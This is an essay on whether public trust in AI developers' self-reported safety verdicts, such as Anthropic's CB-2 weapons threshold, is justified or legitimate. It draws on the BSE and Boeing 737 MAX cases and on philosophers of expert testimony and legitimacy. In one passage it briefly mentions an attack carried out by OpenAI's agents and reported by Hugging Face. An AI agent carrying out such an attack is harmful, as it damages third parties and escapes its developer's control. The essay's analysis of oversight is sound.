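The Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011 provided a rare test of whether trust measured before a disaster predicts how people respond afterwards. Visschers and Siegrist had surveyed people in Switzerland five months before the accident, and they surveyed the same people again after it. According to Pauer and colleagues, people's earlier trust in experts and decision-makers predicted how they responded to the risk after the accident. Because the accident couldn't have influenced the earlier answers, the order of events is consistent with the claim that trust helps acceptance last. But trust and acceptance both fell on average, and people who liked nuclear power may have been more trusting beforehand and more forgiving later.

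In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. One reason he gave is that bad news is usually a definite event, such as a leak, whereas good news is often only the absence of leaks. He also argued that people give bad news more weight and find its sources more credible, and that distrust reinforces itself because people who distrust an institution avoid it and interpret its actions in the worst light. He thought conflict over risk was a side effect of participatory democracy, not a result of ignorance or irrationality, and that technological and social changes that destroy trust made it worse.

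His evidence came from 103 students, who rated how much each of 45 imaginary news items would change their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. The bad items had far more effect than the good ones. The only good item that had much effect described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

The good and bad items may not have been equally important. Covering up a safety fault is serious, while a year without reported faults is roughly what a plant is supposed to deliver. To show a true asymmetry, researchers would need good and bad events that matter equally, and they have no agreed scale for measuring that.

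Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) raised another objection in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, based on a survey of 396 people in Britain about GM food. Overall, bad news again had more effect than good news. But most people in Britain opposed GM food, and opponents would naturally find bad news about it more convincing. When Poortinga and Pidgeon grouped people by attitude, those clearly for or against GM food mostly interpreted events to fit what they already believed. Bad news still had more effect than good news only among people with intermediate attitudes.

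The asymmetry principle therefore applies mainly to undecided people, and AI developers face many of them. If the many Americans with no opinion of Anthropic respond as the intermediate group in Britain did, the first bad news they hear will affect their trust more than years of competent work, while people who already like or dislike the company will hardly change their views.

People in the same survey thought the most important things for keeping trust in the regulation of GM crops were labelling, public consultation, making companies liable for damage, and a test that could detect GM produce. Each of these gives someone outside the industry information about it or power over it, like the citizens' board in Slovic's study. In *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, Bearth and Siegrist (2021) question the common complaint that the public has too little trust. If people ask for labels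 and liability, a regulator may do better to provide them than to complain that people don't trust it.

### A model of recovery

The model of trust and controversy by Lai and colleagues consists of two equations, from which one can work out how fast trust recovers. In the first, T is the list of everyone's current trust, and S is the list of how much controversy each person perceives:

next T = A W T + (I − A) T₁ + B S.

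W represents who influences whom, and A represents how susceptible each person is to that influence. T₁ is people's initial trust. B is negative, and its size determines how much a given controversy lowers each person's trust.

Perceived controversy is a constant baseline plus a memory, H, of what has gone before. The memory changes according to

next H = γH + αT + βS.

Here γ is the share of the memory that survives each step, β is how strongly controversy leads to more controversy, and α is how much trust adds to controversy. Lai and colleagues set α at zero or above, partly because people react strongly when something they expected to be nearly perfect fails. They present this as a modelling choice, not a measured result.

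In the simulations, trust and controversy affect each other only weakly, so the eigenvalue condition for recovery is almost exactly γ + β < 1. With γ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, about 90% of a disturbance to the memory carries over to the next step, so half of it is gone after roughly seven steps. If β rises to 0.49, the disturbance takes about 69 steps to halve. If β is 0.55, the disturbance grows by about 5% a step and doubles in about 14 steps.

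In this model, no scandal, however large, can by itself make a stable system unstable. Only a change in the parameters can, for instance if social media made each controversy contribute more to the next. A regulator who accepted the model would therefore worry less about the worst single incident and more about whether old incidents keep returning to the news.

Because the equations are linear, an unusually calm period would raise trust by exactly as much as an equally large controversy would lower it, and both effects would fade at the same speed. Slovic's asymmetry can't occur in such a model, even though Lai and colleagues cite him to support making B negative. The model also has no tipping points, and a betrayal can't change people permanently in it.

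The model is also not based on field data. Lai and colleagues ran it with five or ten simulated people and mostly random starting values. Until someone fits it to repeated surveys or social-media data, nobody knows whether γ + β is above or below one for any real public, or whether a time step represents a day or a year.

### British assurances about BSE

British vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. In 1989 a government working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged the risk to humans remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers and officials passed on the judgment more often than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

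The agriculture ministry looked after the farming industry and was also largely responsible for the safety of its food. In 1989 the government responded to the risk by banning cattle brains and spinal cord from human food. But slaughterhouses did not always obey, and shoppers who relied on the ban had no way to know this. When inspectors began unannounced visits in 1995, they found widespread failures.

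On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the human brain. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain. The European Union banned exports of British beef for ten years.

Lord Phillips's official inquiry reported in 2000 that the government had not lied about BSE. The government had believed the risk was remote and feared an alarmist overreaction, so it set out to reassure people. The inquiry called this campaign a mistake and found that the public felt betrayed when the truth came out. Ministers' sincerity did not prevent this, because people had relied on a level of confidence that the evidence had never justified.

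The loss of trust extended beyond beef. Ely, a researcher at the University of Sussex, writes that a series of food scares had stripped away public trust in Europe before the controversy over GM crops began. Taylor-Gooby describes a broader change in which people became less deferential to official judgments and more sceptical of them. But the loss was not permanent everywhere. In 2000 the British government moved food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, separate from the agriculture ministry. Two decades later, most people who knew something about the agency said in its own surveys that they trusted it.

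### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing told airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would need little extra training for the new MAX version. Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and the pilots' manual did not explain the software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in 2017. Boeing employees did much of the certification work under the FAA's long-standing system of delegation.

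In October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor repeatedly set off MCAS, killing 189 people. Boeing then said the MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but kept the aircraft in service, although it estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

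China grounded the aircraft the next day, and many other countries quickly followed. The FAA grounded it two days after China. U.S. airlines could not carry passengers on a MAX again until late 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS and regulators had required new training. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. By then Congress had tightened the rules on delegation.

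So the people checking Boeing's claims depended on Boeing for their pay or information. Passengers did not know this, and most had probably never heard of delegated certification. But the loss of trust did not spread as it had after BSE. Many travellers said they would avoid the MAX, yet Americans flew in record numbers in 2019.

### Commercial aviation over the long run

Few passengers understand how an aircraft stays safe, and they seem to be aware of this. When Pauer and colleagues asked about commercial aviation in 2022, people rated their own knowledge at 3.82 out of 7, below the average of 4.20 across the 33 hazards in the study. Yet they rated their trust in the authorities at 4.30, slightly above the average of 4.03, and the risk at 3.27, below the average of 3.88. Social media showed the opposite pattern, with high claimed knowledge (5.69) and low trust (2.77). The participants were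 mostly students and paid online respondents, so the exact figures don't represent any country's population.

Public trust in the safety of flying is well founded. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight was about one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977, and one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Airlines and manufacturers have told the public for decades that flying is safe, and the claim has become steadily more accurate.

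Regulators license aircraft, airlines and pilots, and foreign regulators can refuse an aircraft that the manufacturer's home country has approved. A separate body investigates crashes and usually publishes its findings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this. It does not regulate airlines, so it has no approvals of its own to defend. Since 1976, NASA has also collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots, who gain some protection from penalties by reporting them. Passengers rarely read any of this, but the findings lead to changes in the aircraft they board.

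### What separates the cases

Neither honesty nor delegation explains the difference between the cases. The British government believed what it said about beef, while two of Boeing's pilots deceived the regulator, yet BSE seems to have done more lasting harm to public trust. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became safer, so delegation can't cause failure on its own.

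A better explanation may be how quickly mistakes become visible. A crash is public within hours, and investigators can usually trace its cause. People who caught the human form of BSE fell ill years after eating infected meat, so a reassuring claim could keep circulating long after it had become dangerous. The aviation industry could learn from each failure before making many more like it, and passengers could judge fairly reliably how well the system worked.

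Someone also has to be free to act on a warning. After the second 737 MAX crash, China and Europe could ground the aircraft without the FAA's permission. In Britain, the ministry that had vouched for beef also oversaw the industry that a warning would hurt, and its critics had no power to close slaughterhouses. The later success of the Food Standards Agency suggests that it helped to separate food safety from oversight of the industry, although the agency has also been lucky not to face another crisis like BSE.

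These three cases can't prove that visible failures and independent checkers sustain trust, because the cases differed in many other ways. People worried about beef can buy chicken, but people with family overseas may have to fly, so full aircraft are partly evidence of need rather than trust. The low death rate in flying might also sustain trust by itself, whatever people think of the FAA.

AI developers make both kinds of claim. The July attack by OpenAI's agents was more like a plane crash, because Hugging Face noticed and reported it within days without asking OpenAI. A mistaken claim that a model falls below CB-2 would be more like BSE, since the model could be on sale for months before anyone misused it, and investigators might never trace the resulting weapon to the model. The public also can't learn from a long series of such failures, as it did with aircraft, if the first one could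 kill thousands of people.

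## When is it reasonable to trust without understanding?

Airline passengers can trust the people who keep aircraft safe because a long public record supports that trust. Claims about novel weapons have no such record, so a citizen who reads that Opus 5.5 falls below CB-2 needs some other reason to believe it. She may have one even if she knows no biology, just as people reasonably believe that smoking causes lung cancer although few have read the research.

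### Hardwig's argument from epistemic dependence

Epistemic dependence means having to rely on what others know because one cannot assess the evidence oneself. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that relying on experts in this way is often more rational than thinking for oneself. His argument runs as follows:

1. A layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. For example, she may know that the expert has studied the matter at length and systematically.
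2. These reasons make it rational for her to believe the claim, even if she could not understand the expert's evidence.
3. If she set her own judgment against the expert's, she would be more likely to be wrong, because she has neither done the research nor had the training to do it.
4. On matters where there are experts, she should therefore usually defer to them.

Hardwig rejected many philosophers' assumption that a belief is rational only if the believer has evidence for it. He argued that nobody in a complex society can check more than a small part of what is known. If the assumption were true, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

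Scientists depend on one another too. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, who measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they were looking for. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. The Anthropic staff who sign off on a CB-2 verdict presumably rely on the company's biologists in much the same way.

A layperson may raise objections, but Hardwig held that only someone with the expert's training can judge how good they are. Suppose the citizen suspects that a professional would catch errors that fool a novice, so Opus 5.5 could still help a weapons team that has its own experts. On Hardwig's view, she should put this to a virologist and accept the answer, even if her objection still seems good to her. But she may also think the threshold ought to cover help for such teams, and a virologist has no special authority on that question.

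Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, disputes the premise that experts judge better than laypeople. He cites evidence that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. Hardwig's argument still holds where research can settle the question, as when a chemist tests whether a synthesis works, but it is weaker for forecasts. The CB-2 verdict is partly a forecast, because Anthropic has to predict how much a model would help a weapons programme, and nobody can responsibly test that by giving the model to one.

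Hardwig also allowed exceptions. A layperson can rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. If experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgment where she can. He thought bias matters less in arguments between experts, because they can test each other's reasoning and will detect the bias.

### The cost of becoming informed

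In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs gave a different reason for not studying the evidence, which is that a citizen can expect to gain too little from it to justify the time and effort. Political scientists call this rational ignorance.

Suppose our citizen would need ten hours to read a 200-page system card and values her time at $25 an hour, so reading it costs her $250. Suppose also that a better policy on AI would be worth $10,000 to her, and that her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the policy. Even if reading the card were certain to turn her from the wrong policy to the right one, her expected gain would be

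$10,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $0.001,

or a tenth of a cent.

The calculation changes if she cares about other people. If the better policy were worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people, a one in ten million chance of bringing it about would be worth $30,000. Reading the card would then be worthwhile if it had even a 1% chance of correcting her view, since 1% of $30,000 is $300. But a layperson's chance may be far lower, because ten hours of reading would not teach her whether a weakness at generating ideas would hold back a weapons programme. At a chance of 0.1%, the expected gain falls to $30. So even a public-spirited citizen may do better to spend those ten hours on something else.

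Rational ignorance justifies a citizen in leaving the card unread, but not in believing what Anthropic wrote in it, because she could save the same ten hours by having no opinion. Downs expected citizens to save time by relying on better-informed people whose goals were close to their own. Anthropic shares the citizen's goal of avoiding a weapons disaster, but it also earns money from the release, which she does not.

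### Citizens' aims and experts' means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and experts work out the means. Fuerstein (2019), in *Democratic Representatives as Epistemic Intermediaries*, gives a reason to involve both citizens and experts. What is good for a person depends partly on what she wants, which she usually knows best, and partly on facts she may not know. For example, someone allergic to penicillin should not take it, however much she wants it. Good policy therefore needs expert knowledge to flow down to the people making decisions, and knowledge of citizens' interests and circumstances to flow up.

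In the case of AI, citizens would decide how much risk of a new weapon they would accept in return for, say, faster medical research. Biologists would then judge whether a particular model exceeds that risk. This defence of trust is attractive because citizens would make only the judgments they are competent to make.

But developers don't work this way now. Anthropic wrote the CB-2 threshold, revised it and then decided which models fell below it. The company therefore chose the aim as well as judging the means, and a citizen who defers to it on both has given up choosing the aim, which was supposed to be her role.

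Experts can't keep values out of their part either. Suppose that releasing a model would do 1 unit of good, and that wrongly clearing a dangerous one would do 1,000 units of harm. Release is then worthwhile if the chance of error is below about one in 1,000. If the harm were 10,000 units, the threshold would be about one in 10,000. Two biologists who agreed that the chance was one in 5,000 could still disagree about the release, and no experiment could settle their dispute. Anthropic made this kind of judgment when it decided that it could live with "some uncertainty" about Mythos 5.1. Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that scientists have no special expertise in such value judgments and that ordinary people are entitled to criticise them.

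Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts often understand aims better than the public does, as ecologists do with the value of an ecosystem. The public may therefore do well to give experts a vague goal and let them work out the specifics. But he makes an exception for medicine, where patients know best what they want from their own health. He also thinks that the people who build software for predicting reoffending are unlikely to be experts on fairness. Deciding how much danger strangers should bear for a better chatbot seems closer to these exceptions than to ecology.

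### Arguments against full disclosure

If most citizens cannot judge the raw evidence, publishing all of it would help them little and could do harm. A complete account of why Opus 5.5 falls below CB-2 would have to describe the tasks it did well on and the errors it made. A weapons team could use that account to decide which of the model's answers to trust. Transcripts of successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards would be even more useful to such a team.

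This is a good reason to keep some evidence from the public, but not from vetted specialists, who could read it in confidence. Much of what a sceptic wants to know, such as how many experts tested the model or who paid them, would not help an attacker. And if the developer alone decides what is dangerous to publish, it can withhold what is merely embarrassing without readers knowing the difference. Fuerstein (2012), in *Epistemic Trust and Liberal Justification*, takes a similar position on government. He argues that citizens can have well-founded trust in each other's political claims only if people defend those claims publicly with reasons, but he accepts that this is compatible with some secrecy and some private debate among experts.

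Nguyen objects that openness can make experts worse at their work. Experts often act on reasons that outsiders can't assess, such as a paediatrician's sense that a baby is seriously ill. If they have to justify themselves to the public, they may invent reasons that the public will understand. Under closer supervision, they may avoid any action they can't justify to the public, and eventually they may adopt the public's measure of their work as their own goal.

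The US State Department, for instance, rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have had fewer traffickers to convict, so it would have seemed to be failing. Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, long judged them mainly by how little they spent on overheads. Charities competed for good ratings by cutting these costs, sometimes until they could no longer work effectively.

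The same could happen with dangerous capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz asked what score would have changed Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic named one, its staff might start designing tests around that number and take less notice of a biologist who found the model alarming for reasons that no score reflected.

But Nguyen accepts intrusive oversight where the stakes are high enough and people have good reason to suspect corruption. He also admits that outsiders find it very hard to tell corruption from expertise they don't understand. This matters when a developer judges its own profitable model safe enough without explaining why. A threshold fixed in advance may be crude, but it limits how far a company can rationalize the answer that suits it. Nguyen thinks openness to other experts does less damage than openness to the public, and outside biologists could follow a colleague's reasons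 without needing a score.

The philosopher Stephen John argues in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018) that openness can mislead people who have a false picture of how science works. In 2009 someone published stolen emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. The emails showed the scientists being rude about critics and discussing how to present their data, and some readers who had imagined scientists as perfectly detached wrongly concluded that climate science was unsound. Similarly, a developer that lists fifty faults in a system card could look more dangerous than a careless rival that lists none.

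But hiding the untidy parts of research preserves the false picture, which makes the next leak more damaging. An independent review of the East Anglia affair found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty but criticised their lack of openness. John's argument is also weaker for AI developers than for climate scientists. Many separate research groups supported the main climate findings, so a reader who never saw the emails would still have reached the truth. If Anthropic withheld awkward evidence about CB-2, its readers would have very little else to judge by.

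### Judging the source instead of the science

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, agrees that laypeople can't assess much of what experts tell them, but denies that their trust has to be blind. He lists five kinds of evidence they can use:

- how well experts argue against their rivals
- whether other experts agree
- how others rate their expertise, including through formal qualifications
- whether they have interests or biases
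- whether they have been right before.

Anderson's tests overlap with these. She asks whether experts are competent, honest and responsive to criticism, and then whether the trustworthy ones agree. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can apply her tests to climate change. The tests are harder to apply to the claim that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2.

Goldman's test of argument requires a debate between experts. A layperson who can't follow the science may still notice that one expert answers every point while the other does not, which is some evidence that the first knows more. She cannot apply the test here because no rival expert has argued publicly with Anthropic about Opus 5.5 and CB-2. Smooth presentation can't substitute for that debate, because a system card can be confident and well written whether or not its conclusions are right. Nguyen cites research showing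 that juries tend to trust confident witnesses over those with real expertise.

Qualifications are easier to check, provided the citizen has a name to look up. Anderson ranks sources from laypeople up to the leaders of a field, and gives much more weight to people who regularly publish research in it. By this standard, even a brilliant machine-learning researcher has little authority on viruses. Anthropic attributes its main findings to expert red-teamers, who may well rank near the top. But unless the citizen knows who they were, she has only Anthropic's word that they were experts, so the claim meets this standard only provisionally.

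Anthropic's record of responding to criticism is mixed. Anderson distrusts people who avoid peer review, withhold data for no good reason or keep repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. Anthropic publishes its system cards without peer review. It may have a good reason to withhold some data, but a layperson can't tell. But the company has corrected its own reports and published criticisms of them, though Representative Casar found its answers to him incomplete.

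Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a layperson's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess today may become easy to check later. Few people can predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. If astronomers keep getting such predictions right, people can recognise their expertise without learning any astronomy.

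A developer's verdicts on weapons don't become easy to check in this way. If Opus 5.5 is below CB-2, no attack will result from its help with a novel weapon. If Anthropic is wrong, there will probably be no attack for some time either. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 20% chance that Anthropic is wrong, and that a model above the threshold would lead to a visible attack within a year 5% of the time. After a quiet year, the chance that Anthropic was wrong would still be

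(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8) ≈ 0.19.

A year without incident would have taught her almost nothing. She could look at Anthropic's record on other subjects, such as the biology filters that failed to run for eleven months, but carelessness with filters doesn't show that the company is wrong about biology. She cannot yet apply the test of past record to the verdict itself.

### Conflict of interest

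The CB-2 claim fails the test of interests. Anthropic profits from releasing its models, and a finding that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2 could have delayed the release or made it more expensive.

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of analyses with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to sponsor analyses of drugs they already expect to do well. But the gap is large, and a reader who knew nothing about cancer could still have used it to decide how far to trust a favourable report.

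A stake in the outcome can also distort the judgment of sincere people, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic has described its thresholds as more ambiguous than it had expected. A biologist who works there could reach a convenient verdict without lying, by resolving a series of close calls in the same direction.

Failing this test weakens the claim but doesn't make it worthless. A report's value as evidence depends on how much more likely the source would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. For example, an impartial laboratory might say that a model is "below the threshold" 95% of the time when this is true and 10% of the time when it is false, while a developer might say so 95% of the time when it is true and 50% of the time when it is false. If a citizen began with even odds, the laboratory's report would raise her estimate of the probability that the model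 was below the threshold to about 90%, and the developer's would raise it to about 66%. These numbers are invented, and the citizen has no good way to estimate the real ones. Above all, she would want to know how often the developer would report bad news when there was some to report.

Anthropic sometimes reports bad news, as when it treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. This admission goes against the company's interest, so she can give it more weight than the finding about CB-2. She can reasonably trust Anthropic more on some claims in a system card than on others.

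### Agreement and disagreement among experts

Agreement from other experts could make up for Anthropic's interest in the result, but only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However many followers he has, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right, because they would have agreed with him even if he had been wrong. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

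The citizen who reached 66% confidence on the imaginary developer's word might then hear that a reviewer agrees. If the reviewer read only the developer's summary and would agree with it 90% of the time whether it was right or wrong, his agreement should leave her at 66%. If he tested the model himself, and would agree 90% of the time when the developer was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong, his agreement should raise her confidence to about 85%.

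Mowshowitz's agreement with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 is closer to the first reviewer's. He thinks critically about what Anthropic publishes, but if its graders had made mistakes, he would have relied on the same mistaken figures. Anthropic cites no outside body in support of its CB-2 verdict for Opus 5.5.

Anderson sets a higher standard by requiring a consensus of trustworthy experts. A layperson can look for one in reviews of the research, surveys of specialists or statements from bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences. The claim that humans are changing the climate easily meets this standard. Anderson cites a survey of climate research papers in which 75% accepted the claim, 25% took no position because they dealt with methods or the distant past, and none rejected it.

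No such evidence exists for Opus 5.5, and it may never exist for any particular model. Climate scientists took decades to reach their consensus, whereas Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and a stronger model in November. Researchers could at most agree on how to test models, which would help a layperson judge whether a developer had used a sound method.

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment when there is no expert consensus. This is sensible advice about belief, but a government can't suspend its decision. If it does nothing while it waits for experts to agree, the model goes on sale on the basis of the developer's verdict. Citizens who have no view on whether Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 still need to consider who should bear the risk in the meantime.

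Open disagreement is sometimes more useful to a layperson than silence. When METR criticised Anthropic's February report on automated AI research, a citizen could not have settled the dispute herself. But she could see that METR had the relevant skills, had read non-public material, and had less to gain from the answer than Anthropic did. By Goldman's tests, she had good reason to side with METR, which would have meant treating Anthropic's "very low" rating as unproven rather than wrong.

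### A company reporting on itself

Hardwig's case for deferring to experts assumes that other experts can catch their mistakes. A layperson can trust a physicist without checking for bias partly because rival physicists will check. Without rivals, nobody could detect the bias, so Hardwig's exception for interested parties applies in full.

Scientists at rival developers such as OpenAI or Google probably have the skills to test Opus 5.5 for weapons risks, and they might be motivated to prove Anthropic wrong. But they would need the model without its safeguards, which competitors don't ordinarily give each other. They may not be impartial either, since every developer benefits if the industry's thresholds are lenient. Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is particularly hard for outsiders to detect, because the experts they would consult have it too.

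Rivals and other outsiders can check some safety claims, such as those about newly found software flaws or the strength of a public model's safeguards. By Hardwig's argument, a layperson has good reason to accept these claims once they have passed such checks, but much less reason to accept the verdict on CB-2 or a developer's account of what happens on its own computers.

She would also be wrong to conclude that Opus 5.5 has reached CB-2. Anthropic's interest in the answer makes its claim less trustworthy but isn't evidence that the claim is false, and her own guess would be less informed than the company's. It is most reasonable for her to treat the claim as the opinion of a knowledgeable party with something to sell, like a survey commissioned by a house's seller. She can read such a survey and even think it is probably correct. But few people would buy the house without a survey of their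 own, and a citizen can't commission an independent evaluation of an AI model by herself.

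## Why might widespread trust fail to make governance legitimate?

Suppose three-quarters of Americans came to trust the leaders of AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have a great deal of accepted legitimacy. Several political theorists would still deny that this gave the companies a right to decide how much danger from their models the public must live with, though they disagree about what would be missing.

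### Believing that power is legitimate

Weber treated power as legitimate if people believed it was. The British political theorist David Beetham attacked this view in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). If legitimacy were only a belief, a ruler could acquire it through better publicity, and a regime that lost it would have failed only at public relations. Beetham thought this a hopeless explanation for the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe. He argued that power is legitimate when people's beliefs would justify it, rather than when people believe it is legitimate.

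Beetham set three conditions for legitimacy. Power must follow established rules, beliefs that the powerful and the governed share must justify those rules, and the governed must express their consent through actions such as voting.

Anthropic arguably meets the condition about rules, because it assessed Opus 5.5 under a published policy, although it wrote the policy and can rewrite it. The condition about shared beliefs is harder to meet. Many people think nobody should be the judge in their own case, and most Americans want independent experts to test AI systems. A citizen could hold this principle and still trust Anthropic because she assumes someone else has checked its work. When she learns that Anthropic cites no outside body for its CB-2 verdict on Opus 5.5, she has reason, by her own principle, to object to the arrangement she had trusted. The public has also done little to express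 consent. Buying a subscription shows that a person wants to use Claude, and people who never bought one face the same risk from an engineered pathogen.

Weber wanted to explain why people obey, and a belief can explain this whether or not it is justified. His account can therefore explain why people obey a developer without showing that the developer has a right to its power.

Beetham's own account has a weakness, because the powerful can shape the beliefs he uses as a standard. In the mining town, the company's newspaper might have taught residents that owners always know best. The company could then justify its power with a belief everyone in town shared.

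### Acceptance that power produces

Under a test the philosopher Bernard Williams proposed for such cases, a state must offer each of its subjects a justification for its power that makes sense to them. Aytac (2021) explains in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that Williams derived this requirement from what he called the first political question, how to secure order, safety and trust. A tyrant who keeps order through terror has not answered that question, because life under him is too much like the violence that politics is meant to end. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, defends the requirement against critics who say that Williams tacitly relied on moral claims.

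But a state could also satisfy the requirement by brainwashing people until its justification made sense to them. Williams ruled this out with his critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power it is meant to justify produced that acceptance.

Aytac interprets this as a rule against circular reasoning. For example, teachers might tell their pupils that the state is just. If the pupils ask why they should believe this, they are told that a just state appointed the teachers. The pupils have no independent way to check either claim. The political theorist Enzo Rossi, whom Aytac quotes, likewise holds that the fault in such justifications is epistemic rather than moral. He thinks we should disregard them because they are not what they are presented as, whatever we think of the people who benefit.

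A citizen who reads system cards can reason in a similar circle. She believes that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 because she thinks Anthropic is honest, and she thinks Anthropic is honest because its system cards seem candid. METR's work on Opus 5.5 doesn't break the circle, because it isn't evidence about CB-2.

Developers' publicity differs from what Williams described in two ways. He was writing about coercive power, and no developer can force people to read its announcements. He was also concerned with acceptance that comes only from that power, whereas people also hear about AI from journalists, politicians and critics. If American developers are trying to manufacture acceptance, they have had little success, since most Americans distrust the leaders of these companies.

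Aytac thinks Williams's test is too broad even for states. In his main example, a ruler wins one group's loyalty by discriminating against another. The favoured group accepts the ruler's justification only because of this loyalty, so its acceptance fails the test, even though the ruler has not coerced its members. Similarly, when a police officer arrests a violent man, another citizen may feel safer and start going out late at night. The officer's power has changed her beliefs, perhaps for the worse, but he hasn't used it against her. Aytac would therefore discount people's acceptance only if the power that created it was also exercised over them, directly or indirectly.

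Aytac counts some manipulation as indirect coercion. For example, a state might censor the press and then deliberately exploit its citizens' ignorance. The censorship leaves citizens unable to make an informed decision, and the state could not exploit them this way without it. Aytac limits his argument to state power, but we can use these features to judge what developers do.

Ordinary advertising and appealing products lack the coercive element. *Earned, Not Manufactured* argues that users' trust in chatbots often comes from cognitive biases, human-like cues and design choices, whether or not the chatbot is trustworthy. If users' warmth towards Claude made them believe Anthropic's weapons assessments, Anthropic would have helped produce that belief without coercing anyone. Williams's original wording might not cover this case either, but the circularity that worried him would be present,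 because a pleasant conversation provides no evidence about CB-2.

Hiding a bad test result is closer to censorship, especially if the company threatens people who could reveal it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. OpenAI said it had never taken back any, and it released most former employees from the promise. If such a threat had kept a serious safety problem secret, even Aytac's narrower version of the principle would apply to any public trust that depended on the secret.

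Sincere mistakes are harder to classify. Aytac argues that rulers who share their subjects' bias are not manipulating them, because neither side sees more clearly. British ministers believed their own reassurances about beef, and Anthropic's staff may believe their verdict on CB-2. The public's acceptance in such cases could still count toward legitimacy on Aytac's version, but it would be defective on the purely epistemic reading, because a verdict doesn't become more reliable when people with an interest in it believe it. The epistemic reading seems to suit safety claims better, because a developer's sincerity doesn't help a person harmed by a model it misjudged.

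Every version of the principle faces the objection that all governments influence their citizens' beliefs through schools and public ceremonies, so a strict test would leave no government legitimate. Williams partly answers this by discounting acceptance only when power alone has produced it. For developers, a practical test is how much of the public's trust would remain if people learned where it came from.

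### Lazar's publicity requirement

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people who govern others must use their power for justified ends, in the right way, and with a right to use it. By these standards, public trust could be accurate and free of manipulation and still not make governance legitimate. A developer that never misjudged a model would meet only the standard about ends.

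Lazar adds a publicity requirement. Reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine whether those who govern them follow proper procedures and have the authority to govern. One of his arguments for this starts from authorisation:

1. Nobody has the right to govern others unless the governed have authorised it democratically.
2. Authorisation works like consent, because it makes permissible something that would otherwise be wrong.
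3. Consent is doubtful if people don't know what they are consenting to. They also can't withdraw it effectively if they don't know whether it is still in force.
4. People can therefore authorise power only if they are able to find out who is using it and how.

Lazar illustrates this with a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders a resident to pick up litter she didn't drop. The stranger is a constable, but neither the resident nor the passers-by have any way of knowing this. Lazar concludes that the town has tried and failed to give the constables authority.

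Lazar's other argument starts from equality. When some people have power over others, the two groups are not equals. Those subject to the power can restore some equality by limiting it and removing anyone who exceeds the limits, but only if they can tell when someone has exceeded them. Lazar also holds that social relations depend partly on how people understand them, so people who can't tell whether they are being treated as equals are not equals.

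This last step is debatable, because a woman who can't see her colleagues' payslips may still earn the same as they do. Lazar could reply that she still has unequal standing, since she depends on her employer's goodwill and couldn't protest if her employer began paying her less than them. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the earlier point that people need information to enforce limits on power. That point is enough to support the publicity requirement without the stronger claim about social relations.

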